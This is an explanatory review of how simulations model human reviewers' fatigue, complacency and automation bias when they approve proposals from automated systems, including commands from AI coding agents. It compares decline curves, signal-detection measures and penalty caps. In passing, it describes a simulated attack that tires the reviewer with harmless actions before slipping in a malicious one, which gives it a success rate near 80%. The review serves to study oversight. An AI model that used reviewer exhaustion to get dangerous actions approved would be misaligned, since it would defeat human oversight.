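# Modelling operator fatigue and automation complacency in simulations of human review

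## What is a simulated operator made of?

Human review is a common safeguard on automated systems. A person approves or rejects what the system proposes before it takes effect. People review security alerts, borderline content-moderation decisions and, more recently, commands that AI coding agents are about to run on a company's computers. Designers of these safeguards want to know how many bad proposals the reviewer will stop, and whether that number drops when the queue gets long. Data on this are scarce, so researchers often simulate the reviewer with a few lines of arithmetic.

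A simulated operator stands in for the human who reviews the machine's proposals. "Operator" and "reviewer" mean the same person here. The simulated operator usually starts out accurate and loses a little accuracy with each decision, but never falls below some minimum. Some versions also accept the machine's proposals more readily over time.

### The review loop

Suppose a coding agent, an AI program that runs commands as well as writing code, proposes to delete a folder. A second program, the guard, gives the proposal a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score is below a threshold, the command runs without anyone seeing it. Otherwise it goes to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this arrangement on 125 agent actions that Turan labelled by hand. The threshold sets the escalation rate, the share of cases that reach the person.

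A dangerous command can therefore get through if the guard allows it, or if the guard escalates it and the operator approves it. The detection rate, the share of wrong or dangerous proposals the operator stops, measures only the operator's part. But every escalation adds to the operator's work, so a more cautious guard produces a more tired operator. Turan calls such an operator "endogenous" because the operator's reliability depends on the policy the operator is supposed to back up.

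*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a loop much like this one. A machine either classifies an image itself or passes it to a human expert, whose label is final. The expert never sees a machine answer, so the simulation leaves out some review failures that can occur only when the reviewer sees one.

In both designs the person rules on individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places this at one end of a scale: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Approving each case gives the strongest control but is also the slowest and the most prone to rubber-stamping when volume rises.

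### The parts

The simulated operator needs a starting accuracy, the chance that a rested reviewer gets a case right. Turan sets it at 1.0 but acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when rested, and so treats the resulting danger figures as lower bounds. Zhang and colleagues give example curves that start at 0.8 or 0.9 and, to allow for warming up, rise for a while before they fall.

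Load is the running count of decisions since the last rest. In both simulations, each case the person handles adds one to the count, whether it is hard or easy, and cases the machine handles add nothing. The step is the accuracy lost per further decision. Turan's reviewer loses two percentage points per review after an initial number of reviews that cause no loss. A cap limits the total loss. The same limit can be stated as a floor, the lowest accuracy that results. Turan's floor of 0.2 is equivalent to a cap of 0.8 for a reviewer who started at 1.0.

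Reliance is the probability that the operator accepts a proposal without checking it. It differs from a fall in accuracy because the share of proposals checked multiplies the catch rate. An operator who accepts 30% of proposals unread and catches 90% of the wrong ones among the rest stops 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of all wrong proposals. Neither Turan nor Zhang and colleagues give reliance its own parameter.

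The last component is recovery, the rule for how load goes back down. Zhang and colleagues reset the count between sessions, as a rough equivalent of a night's sleep, and treat recovery within a session, such as during a coffee break, as negligible. Turan's model has no recovery term.

### Four causes that share one counter

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists automation bias, decision fatigue and disengagement as separate ways in which review of AI agents becomes a formality. In simulations, the distinction tends to be less careful. Turan's introduction describes a person at the three-hundredth approval who is both tired and in the habit of clicking "approve", but the model represents that person with a single count of reviews. Such a count can stand for at least four different things.

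Fatigue is a loss of performance caused by work already done or by lack of rest. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* defines mental fatigue as a feeling, often of tiredness and aversion, that accompanies cognitive decline during or after long mental effort. Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues (2022), in *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect*, describe two ways of studying it. Experimenters can measure how performance falls during one long, effortful task, or give people an effortful task followed by a different one and look for worse performance on the second. The second design is more informative for a modeller because it detects an effect of work that isn't tied to one particular screen. Rest should reverse fatigue, and *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* surveys experiments on breaks as short as three to ten minutes, which is a problem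 for models that allow recovery only overnight.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as a monitoring task goes on. Norman Mackworth produced it in the laboratory in the 1940s by having people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional double-length jump. Time on watch drives the decrement. *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity* treats vigilance as close to mental fatigue but distinct from it, and notes that some researchers attribute the drop to boredom, which others dispute. Ending the watch reverses the decrement, and more conspicuous signals make it less likely. A simulation can easily confuse time on watch with workload. A reviewer who sees 20 cases in four hours has a long watch and a light load, while one who clears 300 in an hour has a short watch and a heavy load. A model that estimates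 fatigue by counting decisions would wrongly rate the first reviewer as fresh.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often or less closely than its error rate warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Operators check less mainly because the system has been reliable, particularly when other tasks compete for their attention. Merritt and colleagues add that monitoring less may be rational if the machine is very good, which is why some researchers want to judge monitoring against an optimal rate rather than perfection. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes complacency towards highly reliable systems from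 the loss of vigilance over time. A visible machine failure gives an operator a reason to start checking again, as does occasionally handing the task back to them, but sleep gives no obvious reason to do so.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe people favouring a system's suggestion even in the face of contradictory information. Here the driver is the recommendation itself: *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* traces the bias to the mere presence of an automated system, possibly because agreeing takes the least effort. It can therefore affect the very first case of the day. If that is right, a simulated reviewer who begins at 1.0 has had the bias removed by assumption. The natural way to reverse it is to withhold the recommendation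 until the person has formed a judgement. Telling people to be careful looks less promising, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. (The European Union's AI Act nonetheless requires that overseers stay aware of it.)

Parasuraman and Manzey also argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate them by the type of machine error. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency, because a person who had been watching would have noticed the omission. Nearly all errors in an approval queue are wrong advice. A missing-advice error would be a dangerous action that the guard never escalated, so the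 simulated reviewer would have no chance to notice it.

The distinction between fatigue and complacency affects how a simulation should model recovery. Suppose a reviewer's detection rate has fallen by Friday evening. If the drop came from fatigue, the rate should improve by Monday. But if the reviewer has become complacent after a month in which the machine made no visible mistakes, the rate will still be low on Monday, and a simulation that resets everything overnight will wrongly show a recovery.

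### Why "accuracy" is the wrong number

Most proposals in a working system are fine. That makes overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, a poor guide to safety. Take 100 proposals, 10 of them wrong, and two invented reviewers:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected (of 10) | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 1 | 8 |
| Good proposals approved (of 90) | 81 | 88 |
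| Good proposals rejected | 9 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 20% |

Both reviewers are 90% accurate, but B approves eight times as many wrong proposals as A. A script that approved all 100 proposals would also be 90% accurate.

The errors also differ in severity. In scoring the guard's decisions, Turan gives a penalty of 50 points for automatically allowing an action that should have been blocked and 1 point for interrupting a person over a safe action. Applied to the two reviewers, these penalties total 59 for A (one miss and nine needless rejections) and 402 for B.

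Signal detection theory, a standard framework in the psychology of perception, splits a reviewer's performance into two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the person tells good cases from bad. Criterion is how readily the person says "reject". Both come from the same two rates: the detection rate *H*, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of good proposals the person rejects. Let *z* convert a rate into the matching point on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Then

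sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to reject. Reviewer A has *H* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.1, which gives *d′* ≈ 2.56 and *c* = 0. Reviewer B has *H* = 0.2 and *F* ≈ 0.022, which gives *d′* ≈ 1.17 and *c* ≈ 1.43. So B is worse at telling the cases apart and much more reluctant to reject.

If A's sensitivity stays the same and only the criterion shifts, until A rejects just 2 good proposals, as B does, the formula gives a detection rate of about 71%. A then gets 95 decisions right out of 100, up from 90, but is less safe because it catches 7 wrong proposals instead of 9.

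Research on vigilance faces the same ambiguity. Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in their history of the field, *The vigilance decrement*, that detections can fall because of lower sensitivity, a more conservative criterion, or both. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that shifts in criterion account for much of the observed decline. The detection rate is also not enough by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches all ten wrong proposals. *Beyond detection rate* argues more generally that relying on that one measure hides response bias.

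Using a single accuracy number in a simulation implicitly assumes an answer to this question. Zhang and colleagues use one error rate for every case, whatever the correct answer, which is a reasonable simplification for sorting images into many classes. Applied to approvals, however, it makes a tired reviewer reject more proposals, the opposite of rubber-stamping. At 90% accuracy, the simulated reviewer is Reviewer A, with 18 rejections in all. At 70%, the reviewer catches 7 wrong proposals and rejects 27 good ones, so exhaustion nearly doubles the rejections, to 34. Turan's safety measure avoids this problem by counting only dangerous actions that get through, so its "reliability" is the detection rate, but it leaves out any good actions that a tired reviewer rejects.

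Detection rates are hard to measure on the job because nobody knows which of the approved proposals were wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a seeded-error test, in which the organisation mixes proposals it knows are wrong with the real ones, checks whether reviewers catch them, and blocks them before they can take effect. Deciding which proposals are wrong also takes judgement. Turan had three language-model personas, standing in for human reviewers, label the 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a reviewer's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels count as correct.

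### Why simulate a person at all?

The most stubborn reason to simulate reviewers is that dangerous cases are rare. If one proposal in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer has to decide about 50,000 cases to see 50 dangerous ones, and a fatigue experiment needs those 50 spread over every level of tiredness. Cost is another reason. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) point out that field tests need prototypes and expensive campaigns, and that no campaign covers all the situations an autonomous system may meet. They cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive billions of miles to establish its safety statistically. A simulation can cover far more situations, but it needs models of the machine, the surroundings and the human, and Wang and Pinto consider the human model considerably harder to build than the other two. Its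 ingredients, such as workload, trust, boredom and vigilance, are hidden states that researchers find difficult to define precisely or measure directly.

Simulation also lets a designer try policies that nobody has deployed. Turan runs the same actions through a range of thresholds, for reviewers with an allowance of 10, 25 or 50 free reviews, and then simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action in a stream of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues train their deferral policy by trial and error over simulated sessions, so bad policies don't exhaust real reviewers during training.

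The phrase "human-in-the-loop simulation" is used for two kinds of work. In one, which includes Turan's program, a formula stands in for the person. In the other, a real person works in simulated surroundings. For instance, experimenters have seated working air traffic controllers at a simulated traffic display and then made the conflict-warning aid fail. Such an experiment yields evidence about people, limited by how well the simulator resembles the job, while a program with a formula for the person shows what would follow if people behaved like the formula. Some formula-based work has been checked against human data. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a simple neural network model of an operator and shows that it reproduces several established experimental findings, including the effect of periodically returning control to the operator.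 Turan has not fitted the reviewer's decline to any real reviewers, and names a human study that would do so as the obvious next step.

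## How do simulations make accuracy fall with repeated decisions?

The simplest rule subtracts a fixed amount from accuracy after each decision. An operator who starts at 1.0 and loses 0.02 each time falls to 0.5 after 25 decisions and to zero after 50. Real operators don't get every case wrong after 50 decisions, so the rule needs a minimum accuracy.

Turan keeps the straight line but adds a floor and an initial stretch with no loss at all. If *n* is the load, the operator's reliability is

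*r*(*n*) = max(floor, 1 − slope × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

*C* is the capacity, the number of reviews the person can do before performance starts to decline. The inner "max" holds the penalty at zero until the load passes *C*, and the outer one keeps reliability from dropping below the floor. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With *C* = 25, reliability is still 1.0 at load 25, falls to 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 at load 50, and stays at 0.2 from load 65 onwards. Turan also tries capacities of 10 and 50, for which reliability reaches the floor at loads 50 and 90 respectively.

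A dangerous command that reaches the operator *n*th in the queue gets through with probability 1 − *r*(*n*). The operator is certain to stop it if it comes 20th but has a one-in-five chance if it comes 70th.

Zhang and colleagues use a two-part curve, a warm-up followed by a decline. The session lasts *L* time steps. The operator peaks at *p* and the decline reaches its midpoint at *m*, both expressed as fractions of *L*.

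Warm-up, up to load *pL*: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (*n* / *pL*)²

Decline, after that: accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^[*k*(*n* − *mL*)])

The decline is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the base. The constant *k* sets how steep the middle is. In their first example, the operator starts at 0.9, peaks at 1.0 and falls towards 0.7, with *k* = 0.1, *p* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.375. In a session of 100 steps, accuracy therefore peaks at the fifth decision and falls fastest around the 38th. At load 50, the exponent is 0.1 × (50 − 37.5) = 1.25, and e^1.25 is about 3.49, so accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3/4.49 ≈ 0.77.

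Exponential decay is the other simple choice. Each decision removes a fixed share of the accuracy remaining above the floor, so accuracy falls most after the first decision and by less after each later one. The table compares the four rules. The fixed loss is 0.02 per decision with a floor of 0.2, and the exponential rule removes 2% of the remaining accuracy above the same floor.

| Load | Fixed loss | Turan, *C* = 25 | Zhang and colleagues, first example | Exponential decay |
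|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 65 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The columns measure slightly different things, since Turan's reliability applies only to dangerous commands and Zhang and colleagues' accuracy applies to every image. The disagreement between the rules is still large. After 25 reviews, the reviewer is as accurate as at the start under one rule but lets through half the dangerous proposals under another, a difference that matters to anyone deciding whether to end the shift at that point.

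Zhang and colleagues prefer the sigmoid because performance on simple repetitive tasks often decays exponentially, while complex tasks that need sustained engagement tend to produce sigmoids. Reading pathology slides plausibly belongs in the complex group. Repeatedly approving routine commands seems closer to the simple one. If so, accuracy would fall fastest at the start, and assuming no decline over the first 25 reviews looks generous.

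Because *p* and *m* are fractions of the session, the formula treats the same amount of work as less tiring in a longer session. If the first example runs for 200 steps instead of 100, accuracy at the fiftieth decision is 0.98 rather than 0.77, although the operator has done the same amount of work. Real people might show a similar pattern if they paced themselves for a long shift, but fatigue from work already done wouldn't produce it. This affects the benchmark because it uses the same ranges for *p* and *m* in 200-step sessions for one image collection and 100-step sessions for the other three.

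Oddly, the two pieces also don't quite meet. In the first example the gap is only about one percentage point. But with each parameter at one end of its range for colon slides (peak 1.0, base 0.6, *k* = 0.05, *p* = 0.1, *m* = 0.25), accuracy drops from 1.00 to 0.87 between the tenth decision and the eleventh.

### What makes the operator tired

All four rules count decisions. MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates pilots and other operators, keeps a separate count for each kind of action. In *Modeling the Complexities of Human Performance*, Gore and Jarvis describe a table in which an action such as looking at text on a display has a 1% chance of error for counts up to 99 and a 20% chance from 100 onwards. They call these values placeholders for numbers grounded in research. Because the counts are separate, reading text a hundred times does not raise a simulated operator's chance of error when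 reading symbols. They list this as a limitation.

A modeller could use elapsed time instead of the number of reviews, but converting between them depends on the pace of work. Twenty-five reviews take about four minutes at ten seconds each, and just over two hours at five minutes each. Much of the evidence on people is measured in minutes. Cowley and Gale (1997), in *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*, report that radiologists' performance on a set of breast X-rays fell after 70 or 80 minutes of reading. Converting that to a number of cases requires knowing how fast they read.

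Sleep-based models don't account for the number of decisions made or the time spent on the task. Steven Hursh developed the best-known one, SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness), which is used in FAST, a scheduling tool built for the US Air Force. SAFTE estimates a person's mental effectiveness from the time of day, hours awake, recent sleep and grogginess after waking. A scheduler enters the planned duty and sleep periods and tries to keep the score at 90% or above. Two reviewers with the same shifts and the same sleep get the same score, even if one has cleared 20 cases and the other 300. Turan's formula leaves out sleep, so a reviewer who has been awake for 24 hours still starts the queue at 1.0.

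Simulations can combine these approaches. MIDAS has one penalty for the fatigue an operator brings to the task, which could come from a model such as SAFTE, and another for repetition during the task. It then uses whichever gives the higher chance of error. Gore and Jarvis call this the conservative choice, but it is conservative only compared with averaging, because a simulated operator who is both short of sleep and on the hundredth repetition does no worse than one with only the bigger problem. Adding the penalties, or multiplying the chances of success, would make the two problems together worse than either alone. Gore and Jarvis had not validated the fatigue model against data on people.

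A counting rule must also specify whether cases the machine handles add to the operator's load. In both recent simulations they do not, so the guard's escalation policy alone determines how tired the operator gets. Turan compares a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions with one that escalates 26%. After 50 harmless actions, the load is 44 under the first policy and 13 under the second. For a capacity of 25, reliability is then 0.62 and 1.0, respectively.

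Zhang and colleagues call their version of this assumption selective fatigue, and cite a 2021 study by Hopko and colleagues on fatigue in human–robot collaboration. The assumption is reasonable if the person can rest or do something else until the next case arrives. It is much less reasonable if the person has to watch the machine's decisions go by, because watching produces a vigilance decrement. Letting fatigue build with time over the whole shift would capture this effect, and so would adding a little fatigue for every case the machine handles.

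The counters also leave out difficulty. Turan's 125 actions include 54 ambiguous ones, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised or adversarial ones, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. Each adds one to the load, the same as an obviously harmless command. Suppose a hard case counted as three easy ones (the weight is invented). With a capacity of 25, thirty easy reviews would leave reliability at 0.9, while thirty hard ones would reduce it to its floor. This matters because a sensible guard sends people the hard cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that mental load varies with complexity and plan to let both the load and the error rate depend on the case.

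At a given load, the simulated expert is currently equally accurate on every image, including the machine's most difficult cases, which it can hand over. This makes deferring to a human look better than it is.

### What a break does

The load never falls during a session in either simulation, so neither can show the benefit of a short break. Zhang and colleagues leave out breaks to keep the effect of the deferral policy separate from the effect of recovery. They mention earlier work by Jaber and colleagues, who modelled cycles of fatigue and recovery with exponential functions. An approval simulation could do the same by reducing the load by a fixed share for every minute of rest.

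How much a break helps in a simulation depends on the curve that relates load to accuracy. In Turan's model with a capacity of 25, a break that halves the load raises an operator's accuracy from 0.5 to 1.0 if taken at load 50. The same break at load 130 has no benefit, because accuracy is still at its floor at load 65. In Zhang and colleagues' first example, the break at load 50 raises accuracy from 0.77 to 0.93. The best time for a break in these models therefore depends mostly on where the modeller put the floor.

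Screening records suggest that some effect of repeated decisions resets after a break. In *The time course of cancer detection performance*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues examined over 170,000 breast X-ray cases read by seven people at a British screening centre. The share of women recalled for further tests was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of more than an hour than in the next ten. The two recall rates should be similar if breaks have no effect.

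The reset may not be recovery from fatigue, though. Twenty cases is very early for anyone to be tired, and a model in which fatigue starts only after 25 reviews would show no change by then. We also can't tell from a recall rate whether the recalls were right. The readers may have been more willing to call women back just after a break.

### Where the sigmoid came from

Zhang and colleagues write that the parameters of their curve can come from established research in cognitive psychology, but the sources they cite support this less strongly than their wording suggests.

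The source cited for the warm-up is Newell and Rosenbloom's work on the law of practice. In its usual form, the law is that practice makes people faster, with big gains at first and smaller ones later. The gains in the quadratic warm-up instead start small and grow. In the first example, the first decision adds 0.4 percentage points of accuracy and the fifth adds 3.6.

To support the decline in accuracy, they cite Estes's 2015 paper on the workload curve, subtitled "Subjective mental workload". *Mental Workload* says that Estes's S-shaped curve relates how demanding a task is to how demanding people say it is. This is weak evidence because *Mental Workload* is an unsigned reference page. If its description is right, the curve includes neither accuracy nor a running total of past work.

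The vigilance research they cite does contain sigmoids and does concern performance over time, but the sigmoids don't run over time. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, and Gyles (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, fitted psychometric curves. Such a curve plots how often a person reports a signal against how strong the signal is. It is S-shaped because people nearly always miss very weak signals and nearly always report very strong ones. McCarley and Yamani compared the curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a task. Two blocks can show that performance changed in between, but they cannot show whether it fell in a straight line, exponentially or along a sigmoid. (One of the references for fatigue in prolonged or repetitive tasks is a double-sigmoid model of fatigue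 in mouse muscle.)

The numerical ranges are even harder to trace to psychology. The simulated expert's lowest accuracy is 0.4 to 0.5 on everyday images, 0.6 to 0.7 on colon slides and mouse-bone images, and 0.3 to 0.4 on photographs labelled by emotion. None of the research described above explains why a tired person's lowest accuracy would be about twice as high for colon slides as for emotions.

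Zhang and colleagues make one comparison with real readers, using Cowley and Gale's mammography data. They report that correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings, with no warm-up, and that this closely resembles their "normal fatigue" setting. Performance falls in both cases, but the real readers lost 12 points, while the simulation's ranges for colon slides put 20 to 40 points between peak and base. The real readers also began at 78%, slightly below the lowest starting accuracy in those ranges. The data therefore support some loss over a session of about that length, but provide little support for the warm-up or for a loss as large as the simulated one.

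### What kind of mistake a tired operator makes

The mammography comparison has another problem. Zhang and colleagues use correct recall as overall accuracy, but it is presumably a detection rate, meaning the share of cancers that the radiologists caught. As a result, their simulated expert also gets worse at recognising healthy tissue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that Cowley and Gale's readers caught fewer cancers as the session went on but got better at clearing healthy cases, and they interpret this as a rising threshold for recall. (Their sentence prints "specificity" for both the rise and the fall, but the fall must be in the detection rate to fit that interpretation.)

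When the simulated expert in Zhang and colleagues' study errs, the program picks one of the wrong labels at random, each with equal probability. At 70% accuracy on the four types of colon slide, each wrong label has a 10% chance, so the expert is as likely to call a cancer normal as to confuse it with an adenoma, a growth that can precede cancer. Real mistakes tend to fall between categories that look alike, and this rule cannot reproduce that pattern. The colon and mouse-bone collections include labels from several human annotators, which could have shown which categories people confuse, but the simulation uses their majority vote as the correct answer and generates the expert's errors from a formula.

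Random errors and a shift in criterion lead to very different queues. Take Reviewer A from the earlier example, with 10 wrong proposals and 90 good ones, and suppose the detection rate falls from 90% to 50%:

- Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, applied to a yes-or-no decision, the reviewer now rejects 45 good proposals, and total rejections rise from 18 to 50.
- If only the criterion has moved, the reviewer rejects fewer than one good proposal on average, and total rejections fall to between 5 and 6.

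Both reviewers miss the same five wrong proposals. The first would soon draw complaints from everyone whose work was blocked, while the second would make the queue run more smoothly than before. Turan's model counts only missed dangers, so it gets the second reviewer's misses right but cannot show the drop in wrongful rejections that makes the problem hard to notice.

A better-founded error rule already exists. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, model an operator who is either attentive or not on each trial. When attentive, the operator weighs the evidence against a cutoff, as in ordinary signal detection. During a lapse the operator guesses, whatever is on the screen. The detection rate is then

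*H* = (1 − lapse rate) × *H* when attentive + lapse rate × chance of guessing "signal",

and the false-alarm rate follows the same formula. If Reviewer A lapses on 30% of cases and approves all of those, detection falls to 63%, just as it did with 30% reliance, and wrongful rejections fall from 10% to 7%. Fatigue could enter through the lapse rate, the cutoff, the guesses or the noise in the person's judgement, and each would leave a different mix of errors.

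Gyles and colleagues tested this model on people who judged columns of three-digit numbers, a task more like reading commands than spotting a faint light. Between the first and last four minutes, people lapsed more often and guessed "signal" less often, but their judgements while attentive became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out, and the effect on people's answers was modest. Gyles and colleagues also report that in earlier studies with visual signals, a more conservative cutoff seems to explain most of the fall in detections.

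Fitting such a model to an approval queue would be difficult, because yes-or-no answers yield only two rates, hits and false alarms, and the model has four unknowns. If reviewers hardly ever reject a good proposal, the false alarm rate is already close to zero and has little room to fall, so a shift in the criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe this problem in laboratory tasks.

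## What does a cap on the total penalty do to the results?

Without a cap, a fixed loss per decision eventually pushes the operator's accuracy below zero, which is impossible for a probability. For an operator who starts at an accuracy of 0.95 and loses 0.01 per decision, the formula gives −1.05 after 200 decisions. The program may not crash when this happens. If it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the decision as correct whenever the number is below the operator's accuracy, a negative accuracy makes the operator wrong every time.

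Any cap up to 0.95 would keep accuracy from going negative. Modellers usually choose a smaller one because people's accuracy rarely falls to zero, and their performance tends to level off in long monitoring tasks. Setting the cap at 0.25 therefore means assuming that this operator still gets at least 70% of cases right, however long the shift.

### Long runs depend on the cap, short runs on the step

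Take an invented operator with a starting accuracy of 0.95, a step of 0.01, a cap of 0.25 and a shift of 200 decisions. If the load includes the current decision, accuracy is 0.94 on the first decision, 0.93 on the second, and 0.70 from the 25th onwards. The penalties over the whole shift add up to

0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) + 175 × 0.25 = 3.25 + 43.75 = 47,

or 0.235 per decision, so mean accuracy is 0.715. The table gives the same calculation for a larger step, a larger cap and a shorter shift.

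| Invented operator | Mean accuracy over 20 decisions | Mean accuracy over 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0.01, cap 0.25 | 0.845 | 0.715 |
| Step 0.02, cap 0.25 | 0.772 | 0.707 |
| Step 0.01, cap 0.35 | 0.845 | 0.630 |

Over 200 decisions, doubling the step lowers the operator's average by less than one percentage point, because the operator only reaches 0.70 sooner, by the 13th decision instead of the 25th. Raising the cap to 0.35 lowers the average by 8.5 points. If these figures are detection rates, the share of wrong proposals that get through rises from 28.5% to 29.3% with the larger step, and to 37% with the larger cap. Over only 20 decisions, the larger step lowers the average by about seven points, while the larger cap has no effect because the penalty never exceeds 0.20 at the original step.

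Let *c* be the cap, *s* the step and *N* the number of decisions. The operator reaches the cap after *c*/*s* decisions. In a run longer than that, the mean penalty is approximately *c* − *c*²/(2*sN*). The step affects only the second term, so it matters less as the run gets longer. In a shorter run, the mean penalty is about *sN*/2, which doesn't depend on the cap. A small percentage change in the cap has the same effect on the mean penalty as an equal percentage change in the step when the operator reaches the cap two-thirds of the way through the run, which for this operator means a run of about 37 decisions.

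Turan varies the reviewer's capacity but keeps the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. If the guard escalates all 125 actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, the formula implies that the reviewer lets 52% of the dangerous actions through. Doubling the slope raises this to 58%, while raising the floor to 0.5 cuts it to 35%. The floor also determines the worst case. In Turan's simulated attack, harmless actions tire the reviewer before a malicious one arrives. The attack's chance of success eventually levels off at about 80%, which is one minus the floor, whether the guard escalates most routine actions or only a quarter of them.

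### Hard caps and smooth ones

A hard cap ends the decline abruptly. A smooth cap, such as exponential decay or the sigmoid that Zhang and colleagues use, lets accuracy approach the floor gradually. For exponential decay,

penalty = cap × (1 − e^(−step × load / cap)).

With the original step and cap, the invented operator loses 0.16 at load 25 instead of 0.25, and mean accuracy over 200 decisions is 0.731 instead of 0.715.

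The shape of the cap affects the mean much less than its size does. The shape matters more when a program searches for the best escalation policy, because a hard cap creates a point beyond which extra work adds no penalty. Under a smooth cap, extra work still adds some penalty, but by load 100 another decision adds only about 0.0002 for the invented operator.

### Free work for an exhausted operator

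Under the hard cap, if the guard sends the invented operator one extra harmless case at load 5, accuracy drops by a percentage point on each of the next 19 decisions. At load 25, the same extra case has no effect on accuracy, because the exhausted operator still catches 70% of wrong proposals and cannot get any worse. A policy tuned in this simulation to catch as many wrong proposals as possible will therefore limit what it sends to a fresh operator, then send everything once the operator is exhausted. The simulation thus rewards the policy for overloading the operator when a real person would most need a break.

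Once the simulated expert's accuracy on everyday images is near its floor of 0.4 to 0.5, further work barely tires the expert. The best choice for accuracy is then to hand over any image on which the machine's chance of being right is below that level. Zhang and colleagues' policy can switch to this rule partway through a run because it takes the current load into account, but Turan's guard cannot because it uses one threshold throughout.

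Zhang and colleagues restrain the policy with a budget that sets upper and lower limits on the expert's share of the work, and the training penalises a policy for going outside them. To leave the machine with about 40% of cases, they require the expert to take between 55% and 65%, or 110 to 130 images in a 200-image session. With every parameter in the middle of its range, the expert's accuracy is within two points of its floor by the 120th image. The upper limit prevents unlimited work, but the lower limit can send cases to an expert who is already exhausted. Their accuracy figures for each share of work don't show how often this happens.

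A floor on the detection rate also lets the number of catches grow unrealistically. If the operator always catches at least 70% of wrong proposals, ten times as many proposals means roughly ten times as many catches, without limit. Real reviewers have limited hours, and in *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) treats review as working only while the number of items multiplied by the time each needs stays within those hours. Beyond that, reviewers skip some items or review each one more superficially, and the detection rate falls.

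A hypothetical reviewer has 480 minutes, needs one minute per proposal and catches 95% of the wrong proposals he or she reads. If the unread proposals go through, the detection rate falls to 47.5% with a queue of 960 and to 9.5% with a queue of 4,800. Both rates are far below the invented operator's floor of 70%, although neither calculation includes fatigue.

Naito calls the capacity rule an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites some evidence from patent offices. When promotions gave examiners fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. Naito proposes capping the load admitted to review, using countable features such as the number of claims and pages. A simulation could similarly limit the number of cases per shift. It could also subtract a fixed amount for every case sent to the operator, so that sending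 another case still carries a penalty after the accuracy penalty reaches its cap.

### What supports the floors in use?

The floors in the two simulations range from 0.2 to 0.7. The table compares them with the accuracy of someone who guesses blindly.

| Task | Floor | Loss from peak to floor | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands (Turan) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Everyday images, 100 classes (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.4–0.5 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.01 |
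| Colon slides, 4 classes (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.6–0.7 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.25 |
| Mouse-bone images, 3 classes (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.6–0.7 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.33 |
| Emotions in photographs, 8 classes (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4–0.7 | 0.125 |

These floors don't match the success rate of guessing, which would be a natural floor for someone who has stopped paying attention. The floor for emotions is lower than the one for everyday images, even though a guess is far more likely to be right with 8 classes than with 100. Turan's floor, a detection rate of 0.2, is below guessing, since a reviewer who tossed a coin would stop half the dangerous commands. A rate that low makes sense only if exhausted reviewers approve by default, which Turan assumes rather than measures.

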